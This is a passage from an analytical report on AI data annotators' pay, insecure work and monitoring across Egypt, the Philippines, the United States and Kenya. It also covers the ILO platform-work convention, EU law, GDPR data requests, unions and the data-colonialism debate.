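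Two thirds of respondents spent at least three hours a week at their computers waiting for tasks, and a quarter spent more than eight. Only 30% said they were paid for time without tasks. Someone paid $15 an hour for 29 hours who also spent eight unpaid hours waiting would make $435 for 37 hours, or $11.76 an hour. A quarter of respondents relied on public assistance, mainly food aid and Medicaid, and 23% had health insurance from their employer.

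The annual figure assumes that a worker finds 29 paid hours every week of the year, which seems optimistic given how often people waited. On the other hand, a union is likely to hear more from unhappy workers. The union's conclusion that American data workers face conditions like those in the Global South is fair for unpaid waiting and sudden loss of access, but not for pay, since $15 is about 12 times the Egyptian rate, although rent and food also cost much more in the United States.

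### A fixed wage in the Philippines

Outsourcing firms usually pay their employees even for hours without tasks. Appen, which runs a crowdwork platform, also employs annotators at an office in Cavite, near Manila. When Fairwork (2025) assessed the site, it had about 1,400 data workers, of whom 129 answered a survey and 14 gave long interviews. Workers there received a fixed 16,222.73 pesos ($278) a month, including allowances for rice, laundry and clothing. Their basic pay was 15% above the regional minimum wage.

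Of those surveyed, 57% worried most of the time or always about covering their living costs. Fairwork found too little evidence that Appen paid a living wage. Appen argued that the living wage figure should apply to a whole family, which might have several earners, rather than to each employee. The IBON Foundation, which calculates the figure, told Fairwork to apply it to individuals because nobody could estimate how many earners each family had. Appen's objection has some force for a couple who both work, but not for the parent who told Fairwork that bills and electricity made a second job necessary.

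| | Egypt | Philippines | United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arrangement | Two crowdwork platforms | Appen's office | Contractors to technology companies |
| People surveyed | 639 | 129 | 160 |
| Hourly pay | $1.22 at most | About $1.60, if shifts last eight hours | $15 |
| Monthly income | $59 | $278 | $1,885, with work all year |
| Compared with the minimum wage | 40% of the monthly minimum | Basic pay 15% above the daily minimum | About twice the federal hourly minimum |
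| Time without tasks | Workers bear the loss | The monthly wage stays the same | Most workers receive nothing |

The Philippine staff earned a steady wage, but one in five of those surveyed struggled to meet their targets, and repeatedly missing them could lead to dismissal. Fairwork gave the office four points out of ten. Appen made 15 changes during the assessment, including dropping its screen-monitoring software and giving content moderators ten extra days of leave.

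### Fairwork's ratings of platforms

Platforms did worse. Fairwork (2025) rated 16 online work platforms out of ten, giving Appen's platform three points, Remotasks two, Clickworker one, and Microworkers and Amazon Mechanical Turk none. The Oxford Internet Institute reported the same scores for these five platforms for 2023, except that Remotasks had one point.

Only four platforms could show that most of their workers earned at least the local minimum wage, and none of the four specialises in data labelling. Remotasks earned its two points for limiting competition between workers and dealing with health risks, and none for pay. A missing point means Fairwork found no proof, so a platform may pay better than its score suggests, particularly if its managers declined to provide evidence.

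Fairwork also surveyed a non-representative sample of 776 workers in 100 countries, with no more than about 70 from each global platform. Workplace Insight's *Online gig economy is failing to meet even the most basic labour* reports that 31% had gone unpaid for some work and 38% had been paid late.

Platforms can improve their scores quickly. Elharefa, an Egyptian platform for many kinds of freelance work, rose from one point to eight after making 14 changes to its terms of service. Part of that rise reflects improvements to the written rules, and workers' pay will show whether clients follow them.

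### Why AI companies hired professionals

While general annotators struggled to find enough paid hours, AI companies began offering much higher rates to lawyers, doctors and programmers. Josh Dzieza interviewed dozens of these workers for a feature in The Verge, summarised by Longreads. He attributes the higher offers to developers' worry that their models had stopped improving quickly. Training on people's preferences had produced chatbots that sounded clever but made too many mistakes to be useful at work.

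Programming was the exception, because a computer can run code and check whether it works. A model can try thousands of solutions and learn from those that pass. No program can check a legal memo or a hospital discharge plan in the same way, so AI companies pay professionals to write the marking criteria for such work.

Professionals also write ideal answers and explain each step they took. Some write questions that the client's model gets wrong, known as stumpers, because the model learns little from questions it can already answer. In larger projects, a team of consultants or lawyers spends days playing the staff of an imaginary company and produces a hundred or more emails, slides and forecasts. Other workers then set tasks for a model within that company.

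Mercor, the best-known vendor, started in 2023 by matching foreign engineers with technology companies using AI-run interviews. It moved into training data after AI developers kept asking it for experts. Its competitors include Surge AI, which runs the DataAnnotation platform, and Outlier, which Scale AI owns.

The platforms found plenty of applicants. Bianet's *Humans in the machine* (2026) describes a workforce of laid-off professionals, underemployed writers, people with full-time jobs who work for the platforms at night, and recent graduates who can't find anything else. Remotasks had also found educated people in Venezuela whose professions no longer supported them, though the American workers could ask for much more money.

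### Advertised rates and actual earnings

In October 2026, recruiters were advertising up to $400 an hour for civil rights lawyers, $170 for specialists in condensed matter physics and $120 for software engineers, according to a Bloomberg report cited in PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026). A month later, in *AI companies are paying white-collar experts to train LLMs*, Malone (2026) described offers of $100 an hour or more as common enough to raise questions about job security in the experts' own professions.

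The rate of $400 is exceptional even among lawyers. AITraining.jobs' *The AI Training Rate Card*, which collects advertisements from vendors' job boards, compared 11 platforms' rates for legal work in early December 2026. The median advertised rate was $141 an hour on the best-paying platform and $20 on the worst. For law, medicine and finance jobs open to Americans, Surge AI's median was $300 and Volga Partners' was $24. Across ten kinds of work, the best-paying platform typically advertised more than four times the rate of the worst.

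These figures cover only the 3,988 advertisements that a commercial job site found with a stated hourly rate. An advertisement for one specialist counts as much as one for a thousand generalists. A surgeon and an insurance clerk may fall into the same category, which would make the pay gap between platforms look wider than it is for identical work. Still, the spread resembles the one on Mechanical Turk, where the typical worker earned $2 an hour while many requesters paid far more.

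Payments give a better idea of what people earn. Bloomberg reported that Mercor was paying its contractors more than $2 million a day, according to Moneywise's *‘Workers are treated like cattle’*. Mercor has put the number of professionals working on its platform at about 30,000 a week. If both numbers hold for the same period, the average contractor received

$2,000,000 × 7 ÷ 30,000 = about $467 a week.

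That is less than five hours' work at $100 an hour, or about 22 hours' work at $21 an hour. The average includes both higher-paid and lower-paid workers, and Mercor may have paid more since, but most contractors can't have been earning anything like a lawyer's full-time income. A few did well, including a playwright Dzieza met who was earning $10,000 a month.

*The invisible labor of AI*, an Online Journalism Awards page about a prize entry, mentions an estimated cost of $10 billion a year for the data and workers that Mercor supplies to AI developers. That estimate probably covers the whole industry, since $2 million a day is only $730 million a year.

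Investors expect the business to grow. A $750 million funding round valued Mercor at $20 billion in November 2026, twice its value a year earlier, according to EconoTimes' *Mercor’s $20 Billion Valuation Lifts Each Founder’s Estimated Wealth to $4.2 Billion* (2026). EconoTimes took the terms from Gulf News and names the chipmaker Nvidia among the investors.

### Projects that stop overnight

In late 2025, about 5,000 people were labelling videos for Meta through Mercor at $21 an hour, on a project called Musen. Managers had told them the work would last until at least the end of the year. Mercor ended the project in early November and invited them to join Nova, a nearly identical project that paid $16. According to Futurism's *Short Changed*, the company justified the new rate by promising "steadier task volumes" and a higher limit on weekly hours.

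Someone who had worked 30 hours a week on Musen would need to work more than 39 on Nova to earn the same $630, though steadier work does help people who have to wait for tasks. The new rate was also below the minimum wage in California and some other states, but Mercor did not have to pay the minimum wage as long as its workers counted as independent contractors.

Dzieza's account suggests that such interruptions come from how developers buy data as well as from how vendors treat people. Suppose a developer finds that its model is weak at chemistry and orders a batch of questions from a vendor, which hires chemists. Once the batch is finished, the chemists wait while the developer trains the model and checks the results. The developer may then have enough chemistry and want biology, or it may want harder chemistry questions. Harder questions take longer to write, so the vendor's original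 price no longer covers its costs, and the vendor cuts pay or tells people to work faster.

The people waiting for tasks bear the risk, as with the carmakers' waves of orders. A Mercor spokesperson replied that the work was project-based and could "extend, pause, or end at any time", and that many complaints came from people who expected a full-time job.

Workers on Surge AI's platform often learn that they have lost access only when they find their task list empty, which they call the "dash of death". A worker with a master's degree in divinity told Dzieza that he logged in one morning to find no tasks and a support button that no longer worked, and he never learned why.

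### Software that counts the minutes

Mercor's contractors had to install Insightful, a program that recorded their computer activity. The company could deduct time that the software classified as unproductive. A screenwriter complained that she couldn't charge for time spent making coffee. Others turned the program off while they read instructions, or kept working unpaid after reaching a task's time limit, because they feared losing the project. For these contractors, the advertised rate overstated their actual hourly pay even when they had plenty of work.

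Vendors say they need monitoring software to measure hours and catch people who use AI to do the work. Both are reasonable aims for a company that charges clients by the hour for human expertise. But Appen stopped monitoring screens at its Philippine office and kept employing people there, which suggests a vendor can manage without it, at least where supervisors are in the same room. Monitoring on Outlier has led to a privacy complaint.

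Workers have also cited close supervision in lawsuits. They filed three class actions against Mercor within about six months in 2025 and 2026, following similar cases against Surge AI and Scale AI. The workers argue that the companies treat them as self-employed while exercising "extraordinary control" over how and when they work. If a court agrees, they could claim the minimum wage, overtime and perhaps pay for training. Scale AI was settling its case by the time Dzieza's feature appeared, so that case may end without a ruling on whether its annotators were employees.

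### Three months of income

A hypothetical American expert's earnings depend heavily on how many hours of work she gets. In the first month she works 20 hours a week for three weeks at $100 an hour, and then the project stops. The next project always seems about to start, but she gets no tasks for five weeks. In the third month she gets two weeks of 20 hours at a reduced rate of $80 an hour, while an annotator in Appen's Philippine office has work throughout the three months.

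| | Expert on a platform | Annotator in Appen's office |
|---|---|---|
| First month | $6,000 | $278 |
| Second month | $0 | $278 |
| Third month | $3,200 | $278 |
| Total | $9,200 | $834 |
| Paid hours | 100 | About 520 |

The annotator also earns about $60 toward the extra month's salary that Philippine law requires. If the expert spends another 30 unpaid hours on applications, tests and instructions, her effective pay falls from $92 an hour to about $71. She still earns more than ten times as much as the annotator over the three months. The annotator would earn more only if the expert found fewer than nine hours of work at $100 an hour in that time.

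But she has to pay American rent, so a fairer comparison is with the median worker in the American survey, who would earn $5,655 in 13 weeks at $15 an hour. The expert would need 57 hours at $100 an hour to match that, and she might not get them. One Mercor contractor, whom Dzieza calls Katya, had her first project stop after two days. Two eight-hour days at $100 an hour would bring in $1,600, and if no more work followed, the expert would have earned much less than the median worker. She also couldn't have known in advance how many hours she would get, which makes it hard to sign a lease or turn down other work.

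### Rich countries and insecure work

Some data work is clearly growing in rich countries. PYMNTS reports that data annotator ranks fourth on LinkedIn's list of the fastest-growing jobs in the United States, and that experts make up 30% of participants on Prolific, a British platform. But the high rates and the growing number of American lawyers writing marking criteria don't mean that Kenyan or Filipino jobs have moved to the United States. The experts are mostly doing new tasks that clients didn't order when they wanted boxes drawn around cars in images.

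Clients buy skilled work in poorer countries too. Most of the annotators for *OSWorld-Pro*, many of whom needed coding experience, were in India and Nigeria. On the job site, the gap between platforms for law, medicine and finance doubles to 25 to 1 when jobs outside the United States are included. The site attributes this partly to where each platform hires. Europe also has cheaper suppliers. Fairwork's *AI Supply Chain Evaluation* (2026) examined Tinkogroup, an Estonian company whose remote workers are mainly in Ukraine.

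The evidence that insecure terms are spreading to better-paid workers is stronger. A lawyer on Mercor and a Venezuelan on Remotasks have very different work and pay, but both may have to pass unpaid tests, wait for tasks that vanish within minutes and sign contracts that promise no hours. Confidentiality rules also make it hard for either to prove their experience to a new employer. Matthew McMullen, who has worked in the industry since the self-driving-car boom, told Dzieza that this secrecy gives AI developers their power over prices.

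The economist Daron Acemoglu compared the experts to weavers before the industrial revolution, who controlled their own time until machines forced them into factories. The experts have similarly lost control over their working day, but the comparison fits their employment status less well. Factory owners hired the weavers, while Mercor's contractors are supervised and timed but remain self-employed. Many of the contractors also have a profession they can return to if AI leaves enough work in it.

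Glenn Danas, a lawyer whose firm is suing Mercor, fears that if American workers win better terms, vendors will recruit in other countries. That risk is real for tasks that any fluent English speaker can do, but smaller for a question about Californian employment law, which a client needs someone qualified in California to answer.

### Models that label and grade

Models threaten annotators more directly because they now do part of the annotators' work, giving feedback and grading answers against written criteria. Suppose lawyers spend three hours writing criteria for each of 1,000 questions. At $100 an hour, the client pays $300,000 for 3,000 hours of work. If a model then attempts each question 640 times during training, a grading model marks 640,000 answers. At ten minutes per answer, lawyers would need more than 106,000 hours to do the same grading.

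People would therefore work less than 3% of the hours that the job would once have required, but the client would still spend $300,000 on them. So spending on human experts can grow while models make a rising share of the judgements. This benefits the lawyers who write the criteria at the expense of people who would have marked the answers.

Spending figures don't yet show a collapse in demand for people. Appen's revenue fell to about $234 million in 2024, but its contract with Google ended that March. If Google kept paying at the old rate until then, Appen's revenue from other customers rose by roughly 14%. Fairwork also concluded in 2025 that most data preparation and content moderation still depended on people, despite progress in automation and synthetic training data, but models have improved a great deal since.

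Half of the American data workers surveyed by the Communications Workers of America believed they were training AI to replace other people's jobs, and 36% thought it would replace their own. Some experts have already lost work this way. A linguist told Dzieza that he had found steady work writing criteria for questions that a model couldn't answer. By late 2025, the model could find the right papers on any obscure theory or Indigenous language he asked about. He had been submitting three or four sets of criteria a week, and now he was lucky to manage one. The project ended, and five months later he had found no other work.

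Some workers also use AI for work that vendors sell as human. A retail expert had to write requests that a model would fail, and Mercor cut the time allowed for each from eight hours to three and a half. She turned off the monitoring software and asked ChatGPT and Microsoft's Copilot for a task they couldn't do. Then she asked another chatbot whether the result sounded AI-written, and to make it sound more human.

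## Laws and unions that follow the work across borders, 2024 to 2026

An American who thinks Mercor or Surge AI has misclassified her can at least sue in her own country. An annotator in Nairobi who works from home for a platform in San Francisco is in a weaker position. Suppose she labels pictures for a client in Seattle, and the platform's software closes her account while the platform still owes her $90. The contract she accepted at sign-up classifies her as an independent contractor and requires all disputes to be resolved in California, under Californian law.

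To get her money, she has to know which country's law applies, which company is liable and who can make it pay. Kenyan employment law mainly protects employees, so she would first have to show that she is one. The platform has no office in Kenya. The client has never heard of her, and she may not know its name. Kenyan courts have kept Meta as a defendant in the moderators' lawsuits, but those moderators worked in a local contractor's building. Even if she won in Nairobi, she would have to ask an American court to enforce the judgment, which would cost far more than $90.

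### A treaty on platform work

On 12 June 2026 the International Labour Organization (ILO), the United Nations agency where governments, employers and unions jointly write labour standards, adopted Convention No. 193. It is the first treaty to set binding standards for platform work and passed by 406 votes to 8, with 36 abstentions, according to Human Rights Watch's *ILO Adopts Landmark Treaty on Gig Work* (2026).

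Employers had resisted it for years. Jeffrey Vogt, a lawyer at the Solidarity Center, an American labour rights organisation, recalls that an expert meeting in October 2022 ended without conclusions after the employers walked out late at night. The first round of negotiations, in 2025, settled little beyond definitions and scope. Yet only two governments, the United States and New Zealand, voted against the final text. According to Bot Populi, an online magazine on digital policy, 14 others abstained, including India, Japan and the United Kingdom. Each government has two votes, so these 16 could account for four of the eight votes against and 28 of the 36 abstentions. Few employers' delegates can have openly opposed the text.

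The governments that held back are important to data work because most vendors on SOMO's list are American and India is one of the largest suppliers of annotators.

Article 1 of the ILO's *Convention concerning decent work in the platform economy* (2026) defines a digital labour platform as a company or person that uses automated decision-making systems to organise or facilitate paid work at someone's request. The work may be online or in a particular location, and the worker's employment status doesn't matter. This clearly covers the annotator in Nairobi. According to People Matters, Amanda Brown, who negotiated for the workers' side, cited people who label AI training data as an example of those covered.

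The convention also covers intermediaries, which are companies that supply a platform worker's labour through contracts with both the worker and the platform, or as part of a subcontracting chain. UHRS, Microsoft's site for small tasks, seems to fit this description, with Microsoft as the platform and vendors such as Appen as the intermediaries. A country that allows this arrangement would have to decide what each company is responsible for, so that neither could turn away an unpaid worker by referring them to the other.

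The client in Seattle is harder to regulate under the convention because it neither runs the platform nor supplies the workers, and nothing in the convention makes it liable for their pay. Governments can do more about health and safety, because Article 4 requires them to assign responsibilities to platforms, workers and "other relevant actors". A government could count a client that sends annotators violent material as one of those actors.

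### Who gets the minimum wage

Article 9 of the ILO convention requires countries to make sure workers have the correct employment status, guided "mainly by the facts" of how they work and are paid. A platform's use of timers, its fixed prices and its power to close accounts would therefore count for more than the label "independent contractor". De Stefano (2026), in *The ILO Decent Work in the Platform Economy Convention, 2026 (No. 193)*, argues that a worker who can't negotiate prices or build her own client base should not lose protection because of a label. But the convention doesn't require countries to presume that she is an employee, so she may still have to prove it.

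Her pay depends on the outcome. Article 10 requires countries to ensure that all platform workers are paid what they are owed by law or contract, on time and in full. That covers the $90 even if she is self-employed. But only employees are guaranteed a minimum wage. For everyone else, governments must only "give consideration" to one. Vogt calls this the convention's major compromise.

The convention also leaves open whether time spent waiting for tasks counts as work. Someone who earns $40 for 20 hours of tasks, and waits another 20 hours for them to appear, makes $2 an hour if only the tasks count and $1 if the waiting counts too. If the minimum wage were $1.50, the platform would comply under the first method and break the law under the second. Countries that ratify the convention will have to choose a method, and for data work that choice could matter almost as much as employment status.

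### When software closes an account

Article 13 requires the platform to tell the annotator, before she starts work, about automated systems that monitor or evaluate her or make decisions about her work. If such a system then closes her account, Article 15 lets her ask for a written explanation and for a review of both the closure and the unpaid $90. The platform must have "appropriate human involvement" in handling her request.

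De Stefano and Vogt take those words to mean that a person must look at the case properly and be able to reverse the decision. Bot Populi is less confident, because a narrow reading would let an employee approve whatever the software had decided. It adds that the right to a review may be weaker for the self-employed, since under Article 15 countries are to take employment status into account. The broader reading fits the word "review" better, since running the same program again on the same data would achieve little. But it comes from two lawyers close to the unions (De Stefano assisted the workers' side during the negotiations). Judges will have little else to guide them because, as De Stefano notes, the spokespersons for employers and workers settled Article 15 and several others in private.

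Annotators often lose work without losing their accounts, as happens on Surge AI's platform. The right to a review doesn't clearly cover how a platform allocates tasks or scores its workers. The right to an explanation is broader and covers significant decisions about access to work, so if software left an annotator's task list empty, she could at least ask why.

A platform might refuse to give details, arguing that they would help people cheat or reveal trade secrets. Article 24 does require governments to protect commercially sensitive information. Bot Populi suggests platforms could instead publish totals, such as how many accounts they close and how often a review reverses the decision. The totals wouldn't tell the annotator what had happened to her, but they would show whether reviews ever change a decision.

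### Offices that run on software

It is less clear whether the convention covers annotators who work in an outsourcing firm's office. Its definition of a platform doesn't exclude employees or offices. Sama organised work at Meta's request and through Meta's software. If that software made decisions automatically, Sama could count as a platform. Alternatively, Meta could be the platform and Sama the intermediary.

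The objection to this reading is that it is far too broad. Any call centre that routes calls automatically would count as a platform, which most delegates probably did not intend when they voted for a treaty on the "platform economy". Governments may also exclude limited categories of platforms or workers if including them would cause special problems.

No court has had to settle this yet. A sensible test would be how much of the supervision is automated. A program that chooses each person's next task and blocks anyone whose score drops does much the same job as a crowdwork platform, but a team leader who hands out batches of pictures from a spreadsheet is an ordinary supervisor.

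Annotators who fall outside the definition would still have an employee's right to the minimum wage, but they might have less protection from a scoring program than a freelancer doing the same work at home. Wolters Kluwer's *Same Algorithm, Different Rights?* describes this as a wider problem, because the law outside the EU is uneven and some countries have few specific safeguards for workers whose employers use such systems.

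### Kenyan law, "preferably"

Under Article 19, the law of the country where the annotator works should "preferably" govern her terms, "taking into account the contractual arrangements", unless national laws or international agreements provide otherwise. Kenyan law therefore has priority, but the platform's lawyers could cite the phrase about contractual arrangements to defend the Californian clause in her contract.

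De Stefano answers that Article 21 entitles platform workers to easy access to remedies, and that a contract can't override this by making them sue in a distant court at a cost out of proportion to their claim. That argument is strong when the claim is for $90. Kenya could also remove the doubt by passing a law that overrides such clauses for anyone working there.

Enforcement would remain difficult. Under Article 24, each country applies the convention to platforms that operate, and people who work, in its territory. If Kenya ratified and the United States did not, Kenya would have to protect the annotator, but the platform's managers and bank accounts would still be in San Francisco. Kenya could require any platform that recruits there to register a local company or appoint a representative whom workers could sue. MacDonald, Wijekoon and Congiu, in *ILO Adopts Convention Governing Platform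 Workers*, consider American ratification unlikely but expect the convention to influence the law elsewhere.

Annotators can't yet rely on the convention, because it binds only countries that ratify it. Until a country does, the convention is only guidance for its government, according to Eurofound's *Adoption of ILO Convention No. 193 (12 June 2026)* (2026). It comes into force 12 months after the ILO registers the first two ratifications, and since it was adopted in June 2026, it could not take effect before June 2027. The Dutch Treaty Database's *Convention concerning Decent Work in the Platform Economy* gives no date of entry into force. BWI, an international federation of building workers' unions, reports in *Mauritius* that union leaders there met the labour minister on 7 September 2026 to press for ratification.

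### The European presumption of employment

The European Union's Platform Work Directive of 2024 requires every member state to create a presumption of employment. If the facts show that a platform directs and controls a worker, the law treats her as an employee unless the platform proves otherwise. The directive covers online work as well as driving and deliveries.

| | Convention No. 193 | EU Platform Work Directive |
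|---|---|---|
| Who must apply it | Countries that ratify it | All 27 member states |
| Where the work must take place | In a country that has ratified | In the EU, wherever the platform is based |
| Employment status | The facts come first, but countries need not presume employment | Presumption of employment if the facts show direction and control |
| Minimum wage | Guaranteed to employees | Depends on national law, usually for employees |
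| Closing an account | Explanation and review, with "appropriate human involvement" | A person must make the decision, and the worker can ask for an explanation and a review |

If the annotator moved to Lisbon and kept the same contract, she could point to the timer, the fixed prices and the monitoring, and the platform, although based in San Francisco, would have to prove that she was really running her own business. The directive doesn't cover her in Nairobi, even if the client is a carmaker in Munich, because coverage depends on where the work is done. European companies that buy labels from Madagascar or Kenya can therefore carry on as before. The directive may even give platforms a reason to recruit fewer people in Europe, at least for tasks that don't require a European language or qualification.

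Member states had until 2 December 2026 to write the directive into national law. Spain already had a presumption of employment, but only for delivery riders, so it needed broader rules to cover annotators. If a government misses the deadline, a worker generally can't enforce the directive directly against a private company, but she can ask a court to interpret existing national law in line with it and, in some cases, claim compensation from the state. Even in countries that met the deadline, courts have not had time to show how they will treat data work.

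### Asking the company for the file

Some workers outside Europe have tried to use a different European law, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). It entitles people to a copy of the personal data an organisation holds about them, normally within a month. For an employee or contractor, this can include contracts, performance scores and the reasons for a dismissal.

Tighanimine, Pidoux and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing African Content Moderators' Working Conditions*, tested whether African moderators could use this right. Five workers took part as co-researchers. Three in Kenya had worked for Teleperformance, the Paris company that now owns Majorel, and two in Nigeria had worked for Sama, which had an office in the Netherlands. They listed the data they knew the companies had collected, asked each company to confirm that it held data about them, and then requested specific documents.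 If a company held something back, they wrote again, up to three times. The process lasted from November 2024 to March 2025.

Teleperformance and Sama at first refused to give the workers their data, saying that Kenyan law applied. When the workers pointed to the companies' European operations, both sent at least part of what the workers had asked for. Teleperformance made them use an online form that didn't let them request access to their data and a portable copy of it at the same time. It also sent one worker a broken link. Two could no longer log in to see their payslips, and a third could open the payslips but not download them. Sama sent much fuller files, though one worker's confidentiality agreement was missing its second page, which contained eight of the 17 clauses.

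Four of the five eventually received a contract or appointment letter, and the two from Sama also got their confidentiality agreements. These documents help explain why moderators had found it so hard to complain. Teleperformance had hired one of them as a "Swahili customer service representative" and told the worker that the job involved only translation. Pay at Teleperformance started at 30,000 shillings a month, or about $230, and Sama's salary and allowance came to twice that. Both companies offered bonuses of up to 20% for meeting targets that the contracts did not specify. One Sama worker's annual review gave a performance rating of zero and a pay rise of 1,400 shillings.

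Sama's confidentiality agreements covered information about employees and the company's operations, which could include working hours and performance standards. They lasted five years after a worker left and allowed the company to seek a court order against anyone who broke them. A moderator who wanted to discuss her hours with a union had good reason to be afraid, especially if she had never received a copy of what she had signed.

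Tighanimine and colleagues present their work as a proof of concept, and it shows that the method can produce documents, but five people are too few to show what contracts usually contain. Their legal claim is less secure. The GDPR generally applies when a company processes data as part of the activities of a European office, or when the people concerned are in the EU and the company offers them services or monitors them. They describe it too broadly, as covering any organisation whose personal data flow into or out of the EU. Teleperformance's Paris headquarters are a stronger basis for applying the regulation than Sama's Dutch office. The companies' partial replies don't settle whether it applied.

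The annotator in Nairobi would have trouble using this method if her platform had no European office. She could instead try Kenya's Data Protection Act of 2019, which also gives people access to their data and covers foreign companies that process data about people in Kenya. A reply might show how many minutes she had worked, what the platform owed her and why it closed her account. Asking quickly would help, because companies may delete these records. Teleperformance told one worker it had deleted appraisals, attendance records and other files, which it kept for only 12 or 20 months after someone left.

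### The complaints about Outlier

The GDPR is a much stronger tool for annotators who live in Europe. On 27 October 2026 the Austrian privacy group noyb filed five complaints against Scale AI over Outlier, a platform where people write prompts and rank chatbot answers. Each complaint concerns one worker. noyb sent two to the regulator in Austria and one each to regulators in France, Italy and the Netherlands. noyb's *AI training platform Outlier illegally surveils European platform workers* (2026) puts the number of workers on Outlier at more than 900,000.

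Normally one national regulator leads a case against a company that operates across the EU. Scale AI has no main office there, so each worker complained in their own country (Rijo, 2026, *Scale AI faces 5 GDPR complaints over tracking of Outlier AI trainers*). This could produce four different decisions, and it means Scale AI can't count on a single sympathetic or slow regulator.

The complaints concern tracking, identity checks and unanswered requests for data. Up to 19 trackers recorded workers' keystrokes and mouse movements every few seconds as they worked, according to a Reuters report summarised in Bot Mutiny's *Noyb Files Five Complaints Against Scale AI Over Alleged Surveillance* (2026). Researchers at DiPLab, a Paris group that studies platform work, found the recordings could be turned into a video of a whole work session. Workers also had to send identity documents and videos of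 their faces to the verification company Persona, and repeat the checks without being told why.

Rijo reports that some of the trackers belonged to TikTok, LinkedIn and Facebook. If noyb is right, Facebook's owner, Meta, was receiving data about the people who labelled for Scale AI while it was also Scale's client and owned nearly half of the company.

Scale AI told The Register that the claims were unfounded and inaccurate, and that it discloses its practices to contributors and requires their consent. But consent under the GDPR must be freely given, and a worker who has to agree to earn anything may not have a real choice. A source quoted by Eastern Eye defended monitoring software as a way to make sure people are paid correctly. That could justify timing tasks, and identity checks can stop people from selling accounts, but neither purpose requires an advertising tracker.

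The regulators have not yet ruled. The maximum fine for the most serious breaches is €20 million or 4% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. Scale AI's 2025 revenue was just under $1 billion, so 4% would be nearly $40 million. Collecting a fine from a company with no European headquarters could take years, though Scale AI has a reason to cooperate if it wants to keep recruiting Europeans.

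A fine would not go to the workers, but the complaints could still help them in a dispute about employment. In its *Privacy Policy* for contributors, Scale AI says its platforms let people work "when and where they want". But recordings of every few seconds of their work would make it easier to argue that the company controlled what they did once they had logged in. noyb has also asked the regulators to examine how Outlier assigns tasks, which annotators have been asking about since the early days of Spare5.

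Workers may also need to find out which company to pursue. According to Scale AI's *Privacy Policy* for its own staff, the people who do tasks are independent contractors of Smart Ecosystem, Inc. or its subsidiaries. noyb, however, complained about Scale AI itself. The annotator in Nairobi could easily address her $90 claim to the wrong company.

### Unions for people who never meet

The annotator could more easily afford a lawyer if she joined with others who had the same claim. If the platform had closed 200 accounts in Kenya and owed each worker $90, their claims would total $18,000. But she doesn't know the other 199 workers, and the platform has no reason to tell her who they are.

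Moderators in Nairobi founded the African Content Moderators Union in May 2023, after more than 150 of them voted to form it. They came from companies that worked for Facebook, TikTok and OpenAI, and they wanted better pay, more secure contracts and proper psychological care. The union has helped publicise their working conditions, and five of its members wrote the data rights study with Tighanimine and Pidoux. They also prepared step-by-step guides for other workers to request their own files. In *Another Path for AI Regulation*, Le Bonniec (2024) had already written about unions' use of data protection rights, and he is now one of the DiPLab researchers working with noyb.

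The Data Labelers Association, which Kenyan annotators launched around the start of 2025, represents both office workers and people who work alone on platforms. It wants fair pay, clear contracts, mental health support and recognition of data labelling as a profession. Several hundred people joined soon after the launch. The association can publicise bad conditions, advise members and bring claims together, but it has no single employer to bargain with, because its members may work for several platforms and switch between them from week to week.

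A strike is also hard to organise when the platform can offer the same tasks to people in other countries. The Venezuelan annotators who proposed one on Facebook couldn't afford to stop work, and the American raters who won a raise from Appen lost the Google contract a year later, for reasons that are still unclear. Short contracts make organising hard in offices too, because someone with a week left is unlikely to lead a campaign. Tighanimine and colleagues found that Sama had renewed one worker's contract twice for a year, then for a week and then for three months.

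In 2025, unions from several countries, including Kenya, Turkey and the Philippines, formed a global alliance of content moderators. The alliance makes sense because a client that leaves Nairobi to avoid a union may meet the same demands in Manila. It will have much less effect if the client can move to a city where workers haven't organised.

Campaigners have also won improvements without a union contract or a court order. Sama met none of Fairwork's standards at its first assessment, then made 24 changes to its policies and scored five out of ten in 2023. Its score fell to three at the next assessment. Kenyan workers had no way to make the company keep the changes. The main advantage of a law or a collective agreement is that it would have given them one.

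### Flexibility and the threat to leave

Platforms argue that many people don't want an ordinary job. Scale AI told Eastern Eye that its work is flexible and project-based, and that contributors choose when and how they take part. This flexibility benefits people who have children to look after or another job, as nearly half of the Egyptian workers surveyed by Raymond and colleagues did. The preamble to Convention No. 193 also credits platforms with creating work and income.

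An employee can also choose her own hours if her employer agrees. The conflict is mainly about who pays for the time workers spend waiting for tasks. Suppose 1,000 people are logged in to a platform that has enough tasks for 200. Because the platform doesn't pay them to wait, it has no reason to turn anyone away. If it had to pay the minimum wage for every hour online, it would probably let in little more than 200 people. They would have steadier and better-paid work, and almost 800 others would lose the few dollars they occasionally earn. Employers are right that stricter rules would exclude some people who want the work, but under the present system those people wait without pay.

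The other argument is that jobs will leave for cheaper countries. That risk depends partly on the share of the client's price that goes to workers. OpenAI paid Sama $12.50 an hour. If Sama had raised an annotator's hourly pay by half, from $1.50 to $2.25, and passed on the whole increase, the price would have risen by 6%. Few clients would train a new team in another country to save 6%. On a platform where workers receive half of what the client pays, raising pay by half would add 25% to the price, and the platform could move simple tasks elsewhere within a day.

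Clients and vendors also leave for other reasons. Tighanimine and colleagues write that Scale AI stopped operating in Kenya and Nigeria without warning its workers or paying them. Kenya had not passed a new law on platform work that could explain the decision. A country can therefore keep its rules weak and still lose the work, leaving its annotators without jobs or a way to collect their last payment.

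Common international standards would make moving less profitable for platforms, because a platform that left Kenya would face similar rules in the next country. Kenya therefore has good reason to want other supplier countries to ratify Convention No. 193 at the same time. The convention would offer much less protection against relocation if India, which abstained, did not ratify it.

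## Colonialism, ordinary outsourcing or a new opportunity

Kenya and India, which compete for labelling contracts from American companies, were both British colonies. Researchers disagree about how much that history explains. Some describe the trade in labels as a new form of colonialism, while others see ordinary subcontracting, like that in clothing and call centres. Others, more hopeful, see a way for people in poorer countries to sell their skills abroad without a local employer. The disagreement matters for policy because better labour law might be enough to fix bad subcontracting, but a colonial relationship would also be a reason for poorer countries to own and design more of the technology.

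### Data colonialism

Couldry and Mejias (2018) give the broadest colonial account in *Data colonialism*. They compare European empires, which took land and its resources, with companies that record what people write, buy and do, and treat the record as a resource that is theirs to use. In *Making data colonialism liveable*, Couldry and Mejias (2019) accept that the methods and scale of dispossession have changed, but argue that the aim is the same because companies still want "territory" and resources they can turn into profit.

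In an article that Biennale Warszawa (2022) published in Polish, Couldry and Mejias respond to the objection that this is simply capitalism. They argue that capitalism itself grew out of colonialism, since the wealth that European powers gathered around the world fuelled industrial growth. They intend their concept to cover China as well as North America and Europe.

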